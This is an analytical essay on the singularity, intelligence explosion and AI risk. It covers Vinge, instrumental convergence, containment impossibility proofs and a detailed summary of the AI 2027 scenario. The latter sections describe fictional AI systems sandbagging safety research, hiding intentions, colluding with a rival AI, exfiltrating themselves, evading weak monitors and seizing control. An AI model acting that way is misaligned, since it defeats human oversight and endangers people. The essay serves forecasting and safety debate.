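Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might do so only in a narrow field. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. They could become superb at these while remaining mediocre at work that is harder to judge, and software efficiency would then grow much faster than the economy. The wider economy also has a feedback loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In time, AI-run robots and factories could become part of this loop. In the model, it can sustain acceleration even without any improvement in software, though it would be slower than the software loop and much like the growth Hanson expected.

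### The claim that there is no evidence

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a sceptical paper by Mohamed El Louadi from around the beginning of December 2025, takes a harder line. El Louadi writes that after sixty years there were "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described. He says that no AI system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, that experiments aimed at it had made small gains and then levelled off, and that people had devised every important advance in design. Zhang and colleagues agree that the gains levelled off.

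This was correct as a statement about explosions when he wrote it, and the 2026 estimate of feedback below the threshold is consistent with it. But Good's claim was about what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had. The lack of an explosion is strong evidence against predictions of one in the twentieth century, including Good's, but much weaker evidence against his claim about what such a machine would do.

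El Louadi also offers two charts as evidence against the hypothesis, but both have serious faults. One shows the performance of AI systems improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated this line from the growth in computing power used for training, not from measured results, using a 2020 scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with computation. The line would therefore have looked the same even if AI systems had begun to speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

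The other chart compares spending on research and development with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no system can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached the top. Going from 80% to 90% halves the errors, and so does going from 90% to 95%, although the second gain is half as large in points. Rising costs are evidence that ideas become harder to find, but they don't show whether r is above or below 1, because costs rise under the growth equation in both cases before AI does much of the research.

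El Louadi was writing before Anthropic and OpenAI published their 2026 measurements of AI systems taking part in AI research. Those measurements give the feedback itself some empirical support, but nobody has shown that it can sustain itself. Showing that would require knowing whether efficiency still grows faster each year after subtracting the growth of staff, chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the AI companies for the necessary figures: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI systems produce.

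## Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the singularity

Writing fiction led Vernor Vinge to ask what people could know about the world after the singularity. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" was about an animal with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can invent a character who is richer or stronger than he is, but he can't write the thoughts of a more intelligent one, because he is unable to have them.

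Vinge first published the idea in a January 1983 column for the magazine Omni, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the main passages, reprinted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, in silicon or in DNA. He compares that turning point to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into, and expects people to be unable to understand what comes after it. The physical catastrophes he mentions in those passages are nuclear war, disease and overpopulation. Ten years later, he raised extinction as a possible result of superhuman minds. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls the 1983 column the true origin of the warning that AI could cause human extinction, which seems too strong.

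### The essay of 1993

Vinge (1993) made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways such intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that was "awake" and smarter than people, or a large network of computers and their users might "wake up" as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain itself.

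Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. He based his estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged how little anyone knew about the brain's computing power. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which would mean that computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

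Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware progress would flatten early in the 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds stalled around 2005, but chips kept improving in other ways.

Vinge was most interested in the routes to superhuman intelligence that start from people, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought they might be much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped this path would be safer, but he gave up that hope because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. Humans are also shaped by millions of years of deadly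 competition, so he thought a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder.

### Why he expected bans and confinement to fail

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such competitive advantages, economic, military and even artistic, that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

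This argument is strong when each advance brings an advantage and violators can hide their work, but weaker when the work needs large installations that outsiders can find. Enriching uranium brings military advantages too, for example, but inspectors can look for the plants. Whether a ban on AI could work therefore depends partly on how easily someone could develop it in secret, which Vinge didn't discuss. Later in the essay, he also softened his claim that the singularity is inevitable. He compared it to an avalanche that people can't stop, but said that they start it and have some freedom over how.

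The other obvious precaution is to lock the machine up. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner are less than three minutes for his masters.

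The example is less decisive than it looks, because speed gives the prisoner time to think but no new information. If his masters type one question a minute, he waits almost two years for each, and he must work out how to manipulate them from very little evidence. They could also refuse to act on anything he suggests, but then they would get no benefit from him. The real difficulty with confinement is that a machine is useful only if people act on its output, and it can influence the world through whatever they act on.

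Vinge called a human-like mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman" and thought strong superhumanity would be much harder to imagine. He suggested that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of dog life, would probably never reach a human insight. He also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than machines without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous ones. His case against bans rests on the same premise about competition.

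### The horizon argument

In an interview from the 1990s, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, Vinge explained that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The essay has the milder image of an "opaque wall across the future", which he thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into. He did not set out the reasoning in steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

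1. After the singularity, minds smarter than any human will determine what happens.
2. To predict what a mind will do, one must be at least as smart as that mind.
3. So no human will be able to predict what these minds do.
4. So no human can predict what will happen.

The usual argument for the premise about prediction comes from chess. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers built a machine that played better than they did, so they gave up the ability to always predict its moves.

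Vinge's claim is right, with small exceptions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the programmers have no help from a machine, since otherwise they could run a second copy of the program and see what it does. And in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a person already knows the best play, so a superhuman player cannot surprise anyone. Neither exception helps much in the real world, because it is complicated and a test run cannot reproduce everything the system will meet.

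### What chess shows about outcomes

The last step of Vinge's argument is the weak one. A novice playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's twelfth move, but he knows who is going to win. Against a stronger grandmaster, he could predict less of the play and be more certain of the result. On the Elo scale, every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a grandmaster rated 2,600 has odds of about 10,000 to one against a beginner rated 1,000.

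*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to explain how an observer can expect a player to win without knowing which moves it will make. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves. An observer with no idea which is best can give each a probability of 5%, and over many positions such estimates will be accurate. Now suppose that another player, RandomBlue, chooses each move at random, using the probabilities that the observer would assign to Deep Blue. On every turn the observer has the same expectations about both players' moves, yet he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it is probably better than it looks, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out every line of play, so his beliefs about the moves would match his beliefs about the outcome. A human observer has to rely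 on knowing that Deep Blue selects moves that lead to winning.

An observer who knows a system's goal may therefore be able to predict the outcome without predicting the system's actions. This is reassuring only to the extent that the rest of the world resembles a chess game. The rules of chess fix the goal, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote it into the machine. Engineers train current AI systems, however, and can't simply read off what goal, if any, a system has acquired.

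Even someone who knows a system's goal can predict only part of the outcome. The novice knows he will lose, but not which pieces will still be on the board. If a powerful system's goal is to raise a company's profits, an observer might confidently predict the profits but have no idea what will happen to the town where the factory stands, which matters more to the people who live there.

How well people can predict a system also depends on what kinds of action it can take. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine what a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. If a system can write to people, spend money and run programs on other computers, nobody can list everything it might do. And if several superhuman systems with conflicting goals compete, an observer is like someone watching two grandmasters,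 who can't tell which one will win just from knowing that both want to.

Some things will also remain unpredictable to even the most intelligent AI. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather, where small measurement errors grow exponentially, so that after about ten days a simulation is worse than a guess from historical averages. More intelligence does not remove this limit, but the limit may matter less for control than for prediction. A sailor who can't predict next week's gusts can still reach the harbour by correcting his course as he goes.

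Vinge later took a more modest position than the "opaque wall". In September 1998 Robin Hanson invited more than thirty scientists and writers, listed in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, to discuss the idea online. Hanson objected to the comparison between people facing a superhuman mind and goldfish facing human affairs. He argued that goldfish have no abstract concepts, whereas people have a general language and several sciences of the mind, and can grasp in outline how a smarter mind works without following its thoughts. Hanson's *Singularity* (1998) reproduces Vinge's reply that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Vinge added that this did not specify or restrict what the world would be like, and that he liked speculating about it. This position is easier to defend, but it leaves open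 how much people could foresee.

### Predicting a mind whose goal is unknown

The chess argument gives no prediction if the goal is unknown. Some writers hold that a few predictions are still possible, because certain things are useful for almost any goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine. Someone who found metal pipes and superconducting cables in it could infer that it moved fluids and electricity efficiently, and that an intelligent designer had built it, without knowing what it was for.

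Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Even a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. It would have similar reasons to obtain more computing power and to prevent anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced systems of any design unless the builders specifically counteracted them. Armstrong and Sotala, who collected predictions about AI, class this as a claim about the whole field rather than any one approach.

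Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of things that are useful for a wide range of goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody should expect a machine to be kind merely because it is very intelligent. He warned that convergence does not make behaviour easy to predict, because a machine might acquire resources in a way that nobody had thought of.

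*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four co-authors, proves a simplified version. It considers an agent in a world with a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and the agent always acts to collect the highest total. The paper defines a state's power as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible assignments of rewards.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. With 999 states to choose from instead of three, staying on is best in 99.9% of cases. Turner and his co-authors proved more generally that, in worlds with the right symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards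 make it best to keep more options open.

Turner's theorem is about perfect agents and treats their goals as if they were drawn at random. Real trained systems are not perfect maximizers, and Turner later warned against using the result to forecast what training will produce. Engineers also don't choose goals at random. They could aim for one of the 6 cases in 24, though they may not know how to hit it.

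The count also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Suppose the agent could finish any one of three jobs before switching itself off, and each job leaves the world in a different condition. There are then three outcomes with the agent off and three with it on, so a random goal is as likely to favour switching off as staying on.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the wider thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires about how the world should go, and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He found that the agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support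 for expecting catastrophe.

A defender of Bostrom can answer that money, computers and continued existence are how an agent in the real world gets more choices later, which makes Gallow's third bias dangerous enough. This answer has some force, but a fight with humanity over resources would leave a great deal to chance, so the biases can conflict, and which was stronger would depend on the circumstances. An option can also remain unlikely even when a bias favors it. If an agent has a thousand equally likely options and a bias makes one of them ten times as likely, that option still has only about a 1% chance.

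Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect an AI system with unknown goals to resist correction, and a weaker reason to expect it to seize power. It also conflicts with Vinge's strongest statements, because if the world after the singularity is completely unknowable, we cannot say that its rulers will probably want all the resources.

### What the halting problem rules out

Other writers have tried to prove mathematically that people cannot contain a superintelligence. They rely mainly on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem, which shows that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a test existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, test whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then run for ever if the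 test predicted stopping, or stop if it didn't. When the contrary program was given its own text, it would do the opposite of what the test predicted, so the test would be wrong.

Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors extended this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They imagined a perfect containment procedure that would run a program only after establishing that it would not harm people. Suppose someone adds a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program, where it runs once the rest has finished. The combined program does harm if and only if the original one stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

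The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no single test can give the right answer for every possible program, but people can still check some particular programs. Anyone can see that a program that only prints the number 5 will stop. In 2009 a group in Australia completed a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Klainerman makes the same distinction for mathematics, where no procedure can decide every statement but a computer can still search for proofs and often find them.

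A test can also be safe without being complete if it approves only the programs it proves harmless and rejects the rest, including many that would have done no harm. Vinge's objection to rules applies here too, since the rejected programs may be the most useful ones and a competitor may run them.

The proof also does not depend on intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no perfect test can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print "hello", yet people still use ordinary software. Strictly speaking, the result does not apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. A machine with a limited number of states must eventually stop or repeat itself, so in principle someone could run it and find out. But this does not help in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

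The serious obstacles to checking an AI system are more mundane than Turing's theorem. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people, or a model of the world accurate enough to compute it. The worry is what happens when people or other machines act on a large neural network's output, not whether the network will halt, since it finishes each step of its calculation in a predictable time. Because of these obstacles, engineers may never find a proof of safety for such a system.

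### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). His earlier paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), gives the horizon argument as a short proof. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the machine. This contradicts the assumption that the machine is smarter. Yampolskiy limited the claim to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and allowed that statistical forecasts could do better than chance.

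In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy begins his case against control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. A car that took account of what people usually mean would pull over at the first safe place. One that understood the passenger better still might drive to a service station, guessing that he needs a toilet, and one with full authority might stop at a gym because exercise would be good for him. With each step, the passenger gets better results but has less control. Yampolskiy argues that none of these arrangements provides both safety and control. He adds that the order "Disobey!" creates a paradox under explicit control, because obeying it means disobeying it and vice versa.

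The paradox proves only that no machine can carry out every possible command. Soldiers can't either, yet armies still function. The car example is more interesting, but it shows a trade-off rather than an impossibility, and passengers already accept such trade-offs with human drivers. People probably need less than full control over a powerful system. They need to be able to stop, correct and replace it, and none of the proofs shows that this is impossible.

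Max Tegmark and Omohundro take the opposite view in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They propose running powerful AI only on hardware and software with a mathematical proof of safety. A proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, so an untrusted AI could search for it and a small, simple program could verify the result. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the designers only need systems for which a proof exists. The hard part is stating what to prove. It is feasible to prove that a program never opens a network connection, but proving that its advice will never ruin anybody would require the missing definition of harm.

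Yampolskiy's most persuasive point is that those who want to build a superintelligence should have to show that people can control it, which nobody has done. That demand is reasonable, but the lack of such a proof is no evidence that control is impossible.

### Whether uncertainty favours fear

During the 1998 discussion, Bostrom argued that if Vinge were right that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to bring the singularity about in one way rather than another. No present action would have foreseeable effects on that world, so warnings and promises about it would both be pointless.

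Transpolitica answers with the analogy of a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but everybody can predict that the result will be devastating. This shows again that people can know one thing while being ignorant of another. As an argument for alarm, however, the analogy assumes the danger it needs to establish, because people already know what bombs do. The same reasoning would not lead to alarm if the bomb were replaced with a box of unknown medicines.

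A better argument for fear is that people can live only under narrow conditions. They need a certain temperature, breathable air, food and land, and most conceivable arrangements of the planet would kill them. If superhuman minds might rearrange it in any way at all, people's chances of survival look poor. But this argument relies on a view about how many of the possible outcomes are bad and how likely each one is, not just on ignorance of the future. Counting conceivable planets is a doubtful way to estimate those chances, because minds that people have designed and trained on human writing are not a random sample of possible minds. Ignorance of the outcome is also no reason to expect a good one, so people who are hopeful need some positive reason to think that the training will work.

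Vinge thought physical extinction was possible, and that it might not be the most frightening outcome. In the best outcome he described, people would become their own successors and live as long as the universe allowed, though a mind that kept growing for so long might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He ended by doubting that ideas of good and evil, made for separate and unchanging minds, would fit such a world. He wrote that, despite his optimism about technology, he would sometimes have been more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

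## The AI 2027 scenario: AI systems that merge and take control

In April 2025, five authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen et al., 2025), which describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research, deceive the company that built them, merge with a rival Chinese AI and take over the world. It attempts the kind of story that Vinge's editor had told him nobody could write. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text as a story. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

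Eli Lifland and his co-authors admit that the later part of AI 2027 is guesswork, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They wrote it anyway, because a general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win would have taught them little. The detail makes the forecast easier to check but less likely to come true. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has about an 11% chance of happening. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this trade-off and thinks a specific hypothesis can be worth working out even if it is unlikely.

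### From automated coding to a system with its own aims

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are a few months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and each of its systems helps build the next.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained programmer | 1.5 times |
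| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human programmers | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to better methods, which it calls algorithmic progress, and the other half to more computing power, so a fourfold speed-up in methods only about doubles the overall pace. The scenario also allows for the shortage of computing power that sceptics of an intelligence explosion emphasize. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each running at 30 times human speed, yet research goes only four times as fast. In the scenario, the shortage slows the feedback but doesn't stop it, and superintelligence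 arrives in December.

Agent-3 also reasons in a form that people can't read. Earlier models write out their reasoning as text, and each word or piece of a word carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes its internal state, which consists of thousands of numbers, directly to its next step of reasoning, so it can carry over a thousand times more information. AI 2027 says that no leading company was known to have built this into its best models. It also acknowledges that if the first automated researchers still reason honestly in English, people will notice bad intentions much more easily and the story will be considerably more hopeful.

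Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only when someone could check the answer. When no one could, answers that only looked honest earned the same reward as honest ones. Gaining knowledge and influence helps with almost any task, so it was rewarded so often that Agent-4 came to pursue both for their own sake. In this scenario, training produces the drives that Omohundro described. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time, but the collective of copies tries to preserve itself and to expand.

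OpenBrain is about to let Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4, and it makes no attempt to escape. The safety team then finds two warning signs. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to it, as one would expect if it had been using some of its ability for sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, though such probes give false alarms. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say it is very plausible that nobody would catch such a system.

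### The vote and the two endings

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by the autumn its leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind OpenBrain. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the US government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give China the lead. Humanity dies out in the ending where the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and survives in the one where two members switch sides and it votes 6–4 to slow down.

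If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice, until officials would feel helpless without it. AI 2027 suggests that this part of the story would work without superhuman persuasion, even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese system makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the construction of factories. By the end of the year, the factories produce a million robots a month.

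In 2029 the two governments end the arms race by replacing both AI systems with a common successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both peoples, but the two systems have designed it to serve themselves. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030, when people get in the way of building more factories, Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons.

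AI 2027 treats December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The attack comes about two and a half years later, and in between people approve almost every transfer of power to the AI systems. Their growing trust is understandable, since nothing goes wrong. But a disloyal system that waits until it is certain to win would produce the same record as a loyal one, so people can't tell from the record which kind they have.

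If the committee slows down, it first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The safety team then questions isolated copies about their research. Because the copies can no longer coordinate their answers, they tell contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down on that evidence. It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a less capable system that reasons in readable English. OpenBrain then uses each trusted system to check the next. The government meanwhile gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its five nearest American competitors.

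By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, which obeys its makers. DeepCent's system is disloyal to China and secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. Safer-4 would get most of the resources of space, the Chinese system would get the rest, and a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, would enforce the agreement. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while the Chinese government hears only of a peace treaty. In 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government, and a world government forms under American control. People survive and prosper, but a committee of ten to twenty people holds power over the AI systems, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

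The systems merge in both endings, so the vote affects whom the merged system serves. *AI 2027* recommends neither course and describes the technical assumptions of the second as optimistic. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind the scenario proposed in July 2026 that the major powers instead agree to a verifiable slowdown, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

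### Why rival systems might combine

The two systems may cooperate so readily, despite their different goals, because rivals usually have something to gain from a deal, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995. Suppose two equally strong rivals claim the same resources. A fight would destroy 30% of them and the winner would take the rest, so each side has an even chance of getting 70% and can expect 35% on average. If they split everything equally without fighting, each gets 50%. Unless one of them likes to gamble, any split that gives each side more than 35% is better for both than a fight. This is true even if they distrust each other and want different things.

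A deal doesn't require equal strength either. If one side has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 56% from a fight and its rival 14%, so both gain from any deal that gives the stronger side between 56% and 86%. One objection to the scenario is that its American system is far ahead of the Chinese one and has little reason to bargain. The objection is partly right. If the stronger side were 99% sure to win a fight that destroyed only 1%, a deal would still be possible, but the stronger side could expect about 98% from fighting and would offer its rival at most 2%.

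Fearon asked why wars happen if a deal is always available. One reason is that the rivals may disagree about who would win. If each believes it has an 80% chance, each demands at least 56%, and the demands add up to 112%. Another reason is that one side may have no reason to keep a promise later. Suppose one of two equal rivals will soon be certain to win any war. It could then get 70% by fighting, so the other could hope for no more than 30% in a later deal, while it can expect 35% by attacking now. The rising side would gladly promise to settle for half, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger. Two AI projects that are both improving quickly would be in this position.

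In the scenario, Consensus-1's highest priority is to enforce the agreement. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side breaks the agreement after replacing 30% of its chips, Consensus-1 uses that 30% against it. Human governments can't enforce agreements this way because they can't replace their leaders with a jointly designed mind.

It is unclear whether AI systems could do this. Each would need to know the other's goals and what their common successor would do, and nobody can yet determine a trained system's goals by inspecting it. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 learns how to. Without that ability, AI systems would have as much difficulty trusting each other as governments do. Governments would also find it hard to check a deal arranged by the systems. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats offer China a set of tests meant to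 expose its disloyal system. China runs them and the system passes, but it may have sabotaged the results, since it was in charge of security at the data centres.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a deal more than a merger. Two systems could divide the resources and remain separate, and they would need a common successor only if they had no other way to enforce the division. The same reasoning gives the American and Chinese governments a motive to agree on a slowdown before any AI system can bargain for itself. The governments could bargain then because each could still seriously harm the other. By 2029 in the scenario, people have put AI systems in charge of their weapons and have little left to bargain with.

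The AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has three strong American companies instead of one. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it. At DeepCent, it forms what the story calls a "corporate merger" with the Chinese system. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout the company, so neither can betray the other without damaging itself. By the time DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, the system has already smuggled itself out. It then publishes itself on the internet and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American domination. Having more competitors increases the number of people who might shelter a dangerous system as well as the number who might shut it down.

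### One agency or many services

Consensus-1 becomes what Bostrom called a *singleton* in 2006, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a superintelligence, a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so both of the scenario's endings lead to one. Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, which could prevent wars and arms races because it would have no competitors. The danger is that nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. A singleton can arise when one project gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it. According to the bargaining argument, one could also arise between near equals.

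Drexler, whose 2019 report described AI progress as the work of many separate services, thinks collusion among them is avoidable. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. Each does a limited task with limited time and resources, and none needs long-term plans for the world. To collude, they would have to communicate secretly, recognize a common interest and rely on every participant to keep quiet. Developers can make this difficult by training the services differently, erasing their memories between tasks and rewarding them for exposing one another. If 20 independent checkers each had a 10% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one would report it would be 88%.

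This calculation assumes that the checkers are independent. Checkers that share a design and training data may share blind spots, in which case 20 of them are little better than one. In the race ending, weak old models monitor Agent-5, which largely designed the monitoring system. The slowdown ending is closer to Drexler's advice, because OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 by isolating its copies and comparing their answers.

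The disagreement is therefore partly about what companies will choose to build. Drexler is probably right that a business can get most of what it wants from systems that don't share memories or long-term goals. AI 2027 predicts that OpenBrain will link its copies anyway, because a coordinated workforce does research faster and a rival is close behind. The spread of general-purpose agents, which write code, browse the web and operate other software, fits that prediction better than Drexler's view, though such agents can still work under the separation he recommends.

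### Disputes about the timeline

Critics have focused on the dates. AI 2027 bases these largely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For coding tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. AI 2027 projects that if the doubling time kept shrinking, AI systems in March 2027 could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a person years.

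Assuming that the doublings get shorter greatly affects the forecast. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total, so the curve is another hyperbola. A thousandfold increase takes 26 months, and a millionfold increase takes only nine months longer. With steady four-month doublings, these increases would take 40 and 80 months. The forecast therefore depends much less on what AI systems can do now than on an assumption that a few years of data can hardly test. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this objection in a long critique in June 2025.

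In July 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters changed their model, which made its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In December they corrected a wrongly generated graph. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". They note that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would, and that people disagree strongly about how far the trend should accelerate.

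They now prefer to use "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from it, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend that trend. An uplift of 1.5 leaves 0.5, so after one doubling programmers work twice as fast as they would without AI, after two, three times as fast, and after three, five times as fast. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but nobody knows its current value well. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which leaves 3 after subtracting 1, while the lowest gain in METR's survey leaves only 0.4, almost three doublings less.

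Much of the public argument was about what "2027" meant. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been the team's most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that it happens in another year or never. The title and the month-by-month story suggested more confidence than the team had. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030 when the scenario came out.

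### How events have compared with the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. For example, they had expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of 2025, but the best published scores were then about 75%. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. In July 2026 they added that, in a preliminary analysis, the pace had risen to about 75% of what they had predicted.

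The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the averaging method. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, progress in 2025 had a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. They preferred the less flattering method, which speaks for their honesty. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

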